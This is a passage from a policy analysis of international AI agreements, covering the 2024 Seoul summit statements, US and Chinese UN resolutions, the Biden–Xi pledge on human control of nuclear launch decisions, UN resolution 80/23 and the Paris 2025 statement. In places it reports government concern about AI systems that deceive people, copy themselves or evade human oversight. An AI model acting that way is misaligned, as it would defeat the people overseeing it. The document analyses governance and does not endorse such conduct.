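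The ministers described the threat precisely but made only a very loose commitment. Governments could endorse the statement whether they thought AI systems might soon evade human oversight or considered this unlikely but saw no harm in a study.

### China in the talks but not on the list

China's absence from the leaders' Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU had endorsed the day before, is weaker evidence of its views, because China had no opportunity to endorse it. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The declaration is also much vaguer about danger than the ministers' statement. The leaders referred to a "broad range of risks from AI" without mentioning weapons or loss of control. They wrote more about innovation, inclusivity and cooperation between their AI safety institutes, and added an annex on that cooperation.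 Unlike the ministers, they also promised to "protect and promote democratic values".

China attended the ministers' meeting on 22 May but did not adopt the statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the 19 governments that were the main participants. The other 18 adopted the statement, as did nine countries not on that list. In Seoul, unlike at Bletchley, attending was clearly separate from endorsing.

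Press accounts agree with the official lists. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was present but "not part of the agreements", and The Independent reported that it took part in the talks but did not sign. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* claims that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". The official lists contradict this for the ministerial statement, but it may be right about the business one, since at least one Chinese company signed the safety commitments.

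None of these accounts gives a reason for China's absence. The British press release says that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to more engagement. The title of a newsletter from the consultancy Trivium China, *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), suggests that China chose not to endorse the statement, but the hosts may never have asked it to. China was willing to discuss AI risk elsewhere, since its officials had met American officials in Geneva to do so a week earlier.

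A country can also be missing from the list for mundane reasons. Brazil and Ireland both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither is on the Seoul list. Ireland probably didn't disagree with the Seoul statement, since the EU, of which it is a member, endorsed it.

### The American resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. The United States drafted it. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been working since December to win China's support, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), and American diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries asked for the text to mention threats to jobs and to recognize that nobody can benefit from AI without electricity and an internet connection.

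The draft resolution of 11 March had 55 sponsors, not including China. By the time it was adopted, it had 123, including China but not Russia, according to the UN General Assembly's list.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is mainly about development. In it, member states resolve to use AI to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims they set in 2015 for 2030, and to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in access to the technology. The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain".

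In one long paragraph on the risks, the members recognised that the "improper or malicious" design or use of AI could slow development, reinforce inequality and bias, lead to discrimination, undermine the integrity of information and weaken human rights, including privacy. At the end of the list, they added that it could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". This is the closest the resolution comes to the dangers that ministers described in Seoul. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control or weapons, and it does not indicate how severe the harm might be.

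The resolution and the Seoul statement both mention "human oversight", but in response to different problems. Under the resolution, member states should promote oversight of automated decisions, for example by having a person review them, so that people harmed by a decision can seek redress. The danger is that a computer might wrongly refuse someone a loan or a benefit. The ministers in Seoul were referring to oversight that an AI system might evade through deception.

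American officials used stronger language when they spoke for themselves. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative introduced the draft by noting the "many existential challenges" AI posed, and said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". The resolution, which 123 countries sponsored, contains nothing like either remark.

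The resolution China sponsored is stronger in some other respects than one might expect. It encourages countries to test AI systems and reduce their risks before "deployment and use". It also calls on them to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI that is impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law. The testing clause applies only "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities and circumstances", so each government can decide what testing it wants. The human rights clause is stricter, but China's support for it warrants the same caution as its support for the human rights paragraph at Bletchley.

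### The Chinese resolution

China proposed resolution 78/311, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Xinhua article in China Daily, reports that member states held four rounds of consultations beforehand. It also describes more than 140 countries as "saying yes", but that is the number of sponsors. The General Assembly's list shows that the draft had 28 sponsors at first and 143 by the end, including the United States and Russia.

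The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) aims to help developing countries build and use AI themselves. It encourages richer countries to offer training, funding, joint laboratories and technology transfers, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles poorer countries face. Like the American text, it does not cover military uses.

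The Chinese resolution's passage on risk opens almost word for word like the American one, with "improper or malicious" design and use, without adequate safeguards or contrary to international law. The American text then says that these "pose risks that could hinder" development and lists the harms. The Chinese text says only that they "could pose potential risks and challenges", which leaves doubt about whether the risks exist, and it omits the list. Elsewhere the Chinese resolution mentions algorithmic bias and the potential risks of open-source AI, but it has no clause on testing systems before deployment.

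Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, considered the two resolutions complementary. He described the American one as "more general" and said the Chinese one concentrated on capacity-building. He thanked the United States for its "positive role". He also said the international community needed to reduce "the dangers and the risks posed by the development of AI", a plainer statement of concern than China's resolution contains.

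Fu then attacked an American proposal, ten days old, to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which he did not think the United States was fostering. But paragraph 9 of the American resolution uses almost the same words. The United States had put them to the General Assembly in March and sponsored them again in July while preparing the restrictions, so the two governments disagreed about what the phrase required.

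Both resolutions also call for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The United States could therefore sponsor China's text without committing to transfer anything, since it could decline the terms.

The lists of sponsors reflect diplomatic relations at least as much as views on AI. Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay, which all recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing, sponsored the American draft but not the Chinese one. So did India and the Philippines, which have territorial disputes with China. Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela sponsored only the Chinese draft. Yet none of these countries asked for a vote on either. The United States and China sponsored each other's resolutions as a friendly political gesture, but both texts were so general that neither government had to revise its opinion of the danger.

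In May 2026, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, was still citing the July resolution as an example of the country's work on AI governance at the UN, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

### Did precise wording cost China's endorsement?

In September 2024, governments met in Seoul again, for a summit on military AI. They agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse the document, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

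| Date | Text | Most specific danger in it | China's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Catastrophic" harm, with no culprit | Endorsed |
| March 2024 | American UN resolution | Accidents and "malicious actors" | Sponsored |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | A "broad range of risks" | Not invited |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that deceive or copy themselves | Attended, did not endorse |
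| July 2024 | Chinese UN resolution | "Potential risks and challenges" | Proposed |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit document | AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Did not endorse |

If we leave out the leaders' declaration, China accepted all three general texts and neither of the two precise ones, which fits the idea of a trade-off. But five cases are very few, and both precise texts also came from summits in Seoul hosted by an American ally, while two of the three general texts came from the UN.

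Precise wording did not put off governments in general, either. The leaders' declaration was vague, and only ten countries endorsed it, while 27 endorsed the precise ministerial statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. If precise wording lost any country's support, it was China's, so the explanation has to be specific to China.

China is unlikely to have disagreed about the threat from chemical and biological weapons. It had warned of misuse by terrorists in its own initiative of October 2023, it belongs to both conventions the ministers cited, and it voted for Resolution 1540. The ministers also wrote only about non-state actors, so no government had to fear that the paragraph was about itself.

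It is more plausible that China disagreed with paragraph 1.4. China had asked developers to keep AI under human control, but neither its initiative nor the texts it had endorsed describe a system that deceives people or copies itself. Officials in Beijing may have thought the idea too speculative for a joint statement, and the ministers admitted they needed more data. But the subject was evidently not forbidden in China. A Chinese company was able to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has pointed out that China's own AI Safety Commitments reflect them.

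References to democratic values explain very little about China's absence from the ministers' statement. They appear in the leaders' declaration, which China was never in a position to endorse, and not in the ministers' statement. The ministers did mention "shared values" and human rights, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both absolute monarchies, accepted those references. Two months earlier, China had also sponsored an American resolution at the UN that contained much more about human rights.

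The forum's membership is a better explanation. The ministers wrote that they were building on the three priorities "discussed on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit", when the leaders met without China. Endorsing the statement would have meant accepting an agenda from a meeting to which the hosts had not invited Xi. China's initiative opposes "exclusive groups", and Fu told reporters in July that the UN was the "most inclusive" forum for governing AI. China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration even though Britain also kept China out of some meetings there. But the Bletchley governments published their declaration on the first day, before the smaller group met, while the Seoul ministers issued their statement after it had met.

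China may also have been reluctant to accept outside evaluation. By May 2024 it had twice endorsed safety testing in principle, at Bletchley and in the American resolution, but both texts left each country to arrange its own. The Seoul statement called for external evaluations, joint work on testing guidelines, and thresholds that governments would identify together. China had no part in the separate testing statement at Bletchley either. Most of the 27 countries gave up little by agreeing, because they had few or no frontier developers. China had several, and it was the target of American controls on AI chips. It could reasonably have worried that a group of American allies would one day use a common threshold against Chinese models. This is speculation about motives, though, and "external" need not mean foreign.

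The last two explanations fit the evidence best. They are hard to separate, because a government's willingness to let others evaluate its models depends on who the others are. If either is right, China could have largely agreed with the ministers about the danger and still not signed the Seoul statement. Its absence, like its sponsorship of the UN resolutions, is therefore weak evidence of whether it shared their assessment.

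In September 2024, China declined to join dozens of governments in Seoul in stating that humans should make the decisions on nuclear weapons. In November, in a meeting with only the United States, it agreed to nearly the same proposition. The two responses offer a way to tell whether China objected to the wording or the forum.

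## The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during the APEC summit. It was their last meeting before Biden left office. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the agreement as a single sentence in its own account of the meeting. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

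The texts that China had accepted in 2023 and 2024 were mostly vague about danger. The Lima sentence is short and fairly clear, but it states a rule, that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It does not describe anything that might go wrong, and it covers only a small part of what would happen between a radar signal and a missile launch.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, by two researchers at RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, lists NC3's functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out commands. A country that believed it was under attack would go through roughly four steps.

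1. Early warning: satellites and radars look for missile launches. An AI system could try to tell a real attack from a space rocket, a fire or a faulty sensor.
2. Data fusion: officers combine the sensor reports with other intelligence into one picture. AI could do this faster than people can.
3. Decision support: advisers tell the leader how large the attack seems, how many minutes remain and which responses are possible. AI could rank the responses or predict what the enemy would do next.
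4. Launch: the leader decides, and the order goes to crews who check that it is genuine and carry it out. In theory, AI could make the decision itself.

The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision in the fourth step, but does not clearly cover what happens before it or the delivery of the order afterwards.

Much of the known interest in AI concerns the steps before a launch decision. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. American sources discuss better attack warning and "advanced decision support technology". Chinese sources show interest in early warning, command decisions and missile guidance, while Russian ones mention faster detection of threats and help with planning retaliation. Saltini compared what people in the three countries write, which may differ from what their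 armed forces have installed.

ORF makes a reasonable case that AI could make warning systems more accurate and so help prevent an accidental launch. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

The RSIS researchers are more worried because there is little data for training and testing such a system, so one that does well in simulations could still fail in a crisis. An adversary might also corrupt the training data so that the system misses certain threats. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation too much because it seems more objective than a person's, and Petrov might have believed the missiles were real if his system had been more convincing.

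If a president ordered a nuclear strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

### The road to Lima

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader pledge to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, at least where these are critical, and "executing" covers carrying out the order. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats the wording but attributes it only to France and Britain. It isn't clear why the United States is left out.

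Biden and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only that their governments would hold talks about AI. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment by the United States, Britain and France that humans, not AI, would make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

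The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides announced no agreement. After the Lima meeting, both governments called their dialogue on AI "candid and constructive", and in diplomatic language "candid" usually means the two sides disagreed.

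At the Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China declined. The blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons closely followed the 2022 pledge, so it too covered the actions that inform and carry out a decision on using nuclear weapons. The rule China turned down in Seoul was therefore broader than the one it accepted in Lima two months later.

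Sullivan did not say why China had earlier refused or why it later agreed. According to the White House transcript of his briefing, a reporter reminded him of Seoul and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. He replied that he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. Asked again whether the Chinese had moved, he said that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps." This suggests that Washington had wanted the agreement for some time and Beijing had withheld it.

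### The American and Chinese readouts

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the Lima meeting. The first was its formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson added "a bit more" in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The White House published one readout.

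| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The presidents "stressed" the same need | The presidents "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Weigh the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | Weigh the risks and take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
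| Risks of AI in general | "Address the risks of AI systems" | No mention | "Deal with risks of AI systems" |
| Benefits of AI | "AI for good for all" | "AI for good for all" | "AI for good and for all" |

The sentence on nuclear weapons is the same in all three texts except for the verb, so officials very probably agreed on the wording in advance.

The formal Chinese readout does not mention military AI or AI risks, although it was clear by noon on 17 November that Beijing had not rejected either point. The ministry may have left them out to save space or to keep the main readout focused on the relationship as a whole.

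The phrase "prudent and responsible attitude" had appeared in China's AI initiative of October 2023, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still using a version of it for military AI in October 2025. The phrase "maintain human control" had appeared in the Western pledge of 2022. Each side seems to have accepted a sentence from the other, though the readouts don't show who proposed what. If so, the sentence from China was the vaguer one, because a government can develop almost any weapon in a manner that it considers prudent.

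None of the three versions of the nuclear sentence contains the words "artificial intelligence". People have read it as a statement about AI because the governments placed it in their passages on AI, but its literal meaning is broader. The RSIS researchers define AI in NC3 as systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow pre-programmed rules. A rule limited to AI in that sense would permit a simple automatic device that fires missiles when it detects an explosion, but the Lima sentence would not.

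The verb "maintain" implies that both presidents were describing a practice they believed, or at least claimed, was already in place, so neither had to change anything to comply.

In the same meeting, Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and Xi dismissed the accusation as irrational. Xi also criticised the American "small yard, high fences" policy, which restricts exports of the most advanced chips. Sullivan told reporters that Biden had "made no bones about" continuing the policy, to keep China from using such chips against the United States or its allies. The two governments agreed about one narrow military use of AI but disagreed about whether China should be able to buy the hardware for advanced AI.

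### Sullivan's explanation

Washington does not appear to have sought the agreement out of fear that China was about to automate its nuclear forces. When a reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was, he said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and that he did not believe there was "an imminent risk of that".

He worried instead about the long-term danger if the United States and China, which both had significant nuclear forces and were capable in AI, could find almost no "meeting of the minds" in either field. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. He hoped that the two countries could build on it to reduce nuclear risks, by which he meant the whole range of measures against mistakes and miscalculation, not limits on the number of weapons. But he refused to predict any further steps and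 said that these would be up to China.

According to the American official who presented it, the sentence was largely meant to show that the two governments could agree on something. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the sentence poor evidence that they shared an assessment of the threat. One government openly considered the harm remote, and the other published no estimate.

A head of state who can order a nuclear strike also has an obvious interest in keeping that power, whatever he thinks of AI. Xi and Biden could easily have endorsed the principle for this reason alone.

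China's earlier reluctance suggests that agreeing to the sentence had some drawback for Beijing, which might otherwise have accepted it at Woodside. Perhaps Chinese officials didn't want to give Washington a diplomatic success, or feared that one nuclear statement would lead to demands for arms control talks, which China has long resisted. But by the time of the November 2024 statement, Donald Trump had won the presidential election. In its readout, China expressed hope for "a smooth transition of the relationship", and a small concession to the departing president may have helped with that. These explanations are all speculative, and they concern diplomacy more than the danger of AI.

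The agreement did not bind the next administration. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it forward.

### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima sentence doesn't bar either government from using AI in early warning, data fusion or decision support. Saltini's comparison suggests that these are the uses that attract military planners. The sentence doesn't cover conventional weapons either, although in November 2026 Bessent described a further understanding on military decisions.

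The presidents also did not define "control". Suppose an AI system warns a leader that missiles will land in eight minutes and recommends one response. If she has no other information and no time to question anyone, she can approve or refuse the recommendation, but she can hardly judge it. If she has independent reports from radar operators, access to advisers who disagree with the machine and a way to delay, she has much more control. The sentence covers both situations. The problems that governments still have to solve, according to the RSIS researchers, include defining human control and oversight and deciding who is accountable.

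Verification may be harder still. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count warheads, but neither can easily establish how a command computer uses its data. Governments keep NC3 systems isolated and secret to protect them from attack, so they are unlikely to show an adversary the code. Even if a government did, its engineers could change the software afterwards. The readouts do not mention inspections, exchanges of information or any way to raise a suspected violation.

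Still, the sentence might help an official in either country who opposed an automated launch system, because the official could cite their own president's words against it. According to ORF, Chinese specialists have worried about relying too much on AI, so some people in Beijing might use the sentence this way, though outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### The General Assembly votes on AI in nuclear command

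In July 2025, Mexico began consultations on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It presented the draft on 30 October, about a year after the Lima meeting, to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution gave the nuclear powers a chance to affirm human control before all UN members. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) described it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject.

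The resolution "takes note" of the Lima statement, quotes its central words and urges other states to make similar declarations. But Mexico's text goes well beyond Lima, extending the principle of human control from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the whole command network. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. In the second, it urges nuclear powers to publish policies and doctrines that put this into practice, and to affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to voluntarily tell other countries how they do so, "without prejudice to national security".

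Unlike the Lima sentence, the resolution also describes the danger. The Assembly was concerned that AI could shorten the time to respond and distort the information leaders rely on. It listed malfunctions, intrusions, biased data and hallucinations (confident but false outputs) as possible causes of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic had joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

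The United States voted against the text, which quoted the US agreement with China as an example for others to follow. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS. No country with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

### How governments explained their votes

Russia gave the fullest explanation among the opponents. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Russia's delegate thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability. He argued that such sensitive matters belonged primarily in discussions among states with nuclear weapons. He also called the initiative premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, which would leave any commitment open to many interpretations.

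The point about definitions is fair, and it also applies to the Lima statement. But it is a more persuasive reason to start work on a definition than to vote against a text that calls for "common understandings".

France, Britain and the United States explained their votes together, objecting, in RSIS's summary, that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. They were right about this, since the resolution mentions opportunities only for verifying and otherwise supporting nuclear disarmament, and doesn't say that AI might make a warning system more reliable.

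China's explanation resembled those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS. China may also have abstained because Mexico's text urged nuclear powers to publish their doctrines on AI. Speaking against a different resolution on 30 October, China's delegate criticised attempts to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and said that each country should take transparency measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. A few days later, an American delegate complained that China was building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely".

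India's abstention shows that a state could hold the Lima principle and still not vote for the resolution. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate says that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained because it thought that key concepts needed more discussion, that AI might improve NC3 and that governments shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology.

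Some countries without nuclear weapons had similar doubts. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia had the same reservation but voted in favour because it thought the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Switzerland supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph about technical failures. Its delegate thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

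Egypt, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in an attempt to win over the nuclear powers, which had still "elected to turn their back".

### A retreat from the principle, or an objection to the text?

Bjertén and Varella, who write for a disarmament group, thought the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger". Klare linked the American vote to Trump's call for the United States to win a race for "global dominance" in AI. The United States had supported a more general resolution on military AI in 2024, but it voted against a similar one in 2025. Its delegation warned that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI.

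That warning, however, was about the general resolution, which the United States opposed but Britain and France did not. All three opposed the nuclear resolution. If their main reason had been hostility to AI governance at the UN, Britain and France would probably have opposed both resolutions. Britain and France more likely opposed the nuclear one because they are nuclear powers, and the United States may have had both reasons.

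Their votes on other subjects support this. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the United States, Britain and France asked for votes on more than a dozen other texts that autumn, many of them about nuclear disarmament. Mexico's resolution opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody will use them. Governments that depend on nuclear deterrence often resist texts with such language, regardless of what they contain about AI.

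The Assembly voted separately on only two paragraphs, the one about technical failures and the one that put the subject on the agenda for 2026. It held no separate vote on the demand for human control or on the reference to Lima. The opponents did not single out the principle of human control for attack, perhaps because they wanted to avoid a public vote against it, or because they saw no need for one when they were going to reject the whole text anyway.

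There is little sign that Britain and France retreated from the principle of human control. The resolution describes it as their "long-standing policy", and they said they objected to the resolution because it left out the benefits. The American position is less certain because the government had changed since Lima, but the joint explanation, as RSIS reports it, does not reject the principle either. Russia had joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the Lima statement, so it could not have retreated from them.

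This doesn't fully excuse the four nuclear powers that opposed the resolution. They could have voted in favour and recorded their reservations, as Australia did, or abstained, as China and India did. The resolution would not have obliged them to publish secrets. RSIS suggests that they wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. On that reading, they were willing to affirm human control in their own words but not to let other governments specify what it required of them.

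China's record can now help with the question left over from Seoul, whether it objected to the wording or to the forum.

| Text | What humans should control | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western pledge, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute a nuclear decision | Joined | Not a party |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Much the same | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
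| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole NC3 system | Opposed | Abstained |

China did not support the UN resolution, which suggests that the forum was not its main objection in Seoul. It had called the UN the "most inclusive" place to govern AI, and Mexico is not an American ally in the way that South Korea is. China has accepted only the narrowest wording, which does not restrict the use of AI for warning or advice. This points to the scope of the rule as an obstacle, although the resolution also asked for transparency, which China had separate reasons to dislike.

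The United States endorsed the broad rule in 2022 and in Seoul, agreed to the narrow one in Lima, and opposed the broadest a year later. Its officials probably did not change their views on machines starting a nuclear war that often, so the scope of a text is weak evidence of a government's beliefs.

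## The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026

The summit series that began at Bletchley continued in Paris, where France and India chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its statement does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. China endorsed it, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later in New Delhi, all three countries endorsed a declaration that does not mention any specific danger.

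The drafts, speeches and lists of signatories suggest that France and India wanted different things from a summit than Britain had, and that the new American government objected more to the passages on governance and inclusion than to anything about danger. These differences could explain why the texts, read alone, can give the impression that governments had stopped worrying about advanced AI.

### From 18 mentions of risk to one

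The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration as the UK government published it, counting plurals and "risk-based". It occurs once in the Paris statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted in full, and never in the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The Bletchley text is the longest of the three, but not nearly long enough to explain the difference in counts.

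| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Risk" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Harm" or "harmful" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "Governance" | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "Inclusive" | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| "Human rights" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 1 | 10 |

These figures leave out titles and lists of signatories. Word counts are a crude measure, but reading the sentences gives the same result. The Paris statement has no equivalent of the Bletchley paragraph on frontier AI. The only risk it still mentions is "to information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. In the Bletchley declaration, disinformation was a secondary example, something frontier AI "may amplify". The French translation of the Paris statement, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is even more tentative,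 referring to risks that AI "could" pose.

The Paris governments instead listed six priorities, starting with access to AI for countries that lack it. The subjects they gave most space to were these:

- To widen access, nine founding members launched a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which would help with data, computing power, training and money.
- They wanted practical solutions to focus on open AI models, meaning models that others can download and adapt, provided these complied with each country's rules.
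- They wanted innovation to thrive while "avoiding market concentration", so that a few companies would not control the technology.
- On jobs, they planned a network of observatories to study how AI changes workplaces and training.
- They discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on it with the International Energy Agency.

Monopoly, job losses and power consumption are also dangers of a kind, though the governments mostly phrased them as aims. Two commentators on Bletchley had suspected that governments could unite more easily around distant risks than around present problems. In Paris, dozens of governments agreed on a list of present problems, so they can evidently unite around these too if the wording is soft enough.

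The governments kept some of the older language, praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". They noted the voluntary commitments launched there but did not mention the ministers' ambition in Seoul to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. They also reaffirmed the plans UN members had agreed on in 2024 for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

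The Paris statement also says that reaping AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". Technology companies use "trust and safety" as the name for the departments that handle abuse on their platforms. The drafters may have had this narrower meaning in mind, since they capitalised the phrase and ended the same paragraph with information integrity and transparency, although they mentioned Bletchley in between. In either case, the statement treats safety as a condition for enjoying the benefits of AI, while at Bletchley the governments had also treated it as protection against a disaster.

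More surprisingly, the Paris statement doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley participants had agreed to support. Yoshua Bengio's team published the report's first full edition one week before the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

### Why the language changed

The draft of the AI Action Summit statement that EU officials circulated on 7 February already had the single reference to risk, in the same words as the final text. Vance's speech, the best-known event of the summit, was on 11 February, so it did not cause the change.

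American diplomats may still have pressed for changes in private before then, since Trump had taken office on 20 January. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that Washington had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is right, France rejected two of the three demands, because the statement mentions the UN and the environment. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the Bletchley Declaration, which the Biden administration had endorsed. So the American demand, if real, doesn't explain why Bletchley's milder language was also dropped.

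France's own aims are the better-documented cause. CSIS thought the change of name from Britain's "Safety Summit" to France's "Action Summit" showed the shift, since by "action" France largely meant the adoption of AI. According to CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* described the aim as "more sustainable AI working for collective progress and in the public interest", and also advertised France's research, supercomputers and 600 AI start-ups.

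A host that is looking for investors has a reason not to warn of catastrophe in its closing statement. French organisers hoped that the summit would bring investment to Europe's AI sector, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). France announced commitments of more than €109 billion, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, added an EU initiative that brought private and public pledges across Europe to €200 billion. Macron told the audience that France had nuclear power to offer data centres, and answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug".

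France also held a larger summit, inviting more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, which CSIS described as those with more advanced AI capabilities. CSIS thought the larger guest list made consensus much harder. Many of the added countries had few AI companies and more reason to worry about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it. That explains why the statement begins with access. It explains the missing risk language less well, because 22 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's summit also endorsed the Paris statement. They had already accepted the word "catastrophic" and could presumably have done so again if France had put it in the draft.

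France's aims, which included attracting investment, therefore explain most of the change. It is harder to tell how much the new American administration contributed. The first draft that the Commission showed EU members dates from 14 January, six days before Trump's inauguration, so comparing it with the final text would help answer this.

### Vance on opportunity and regulation

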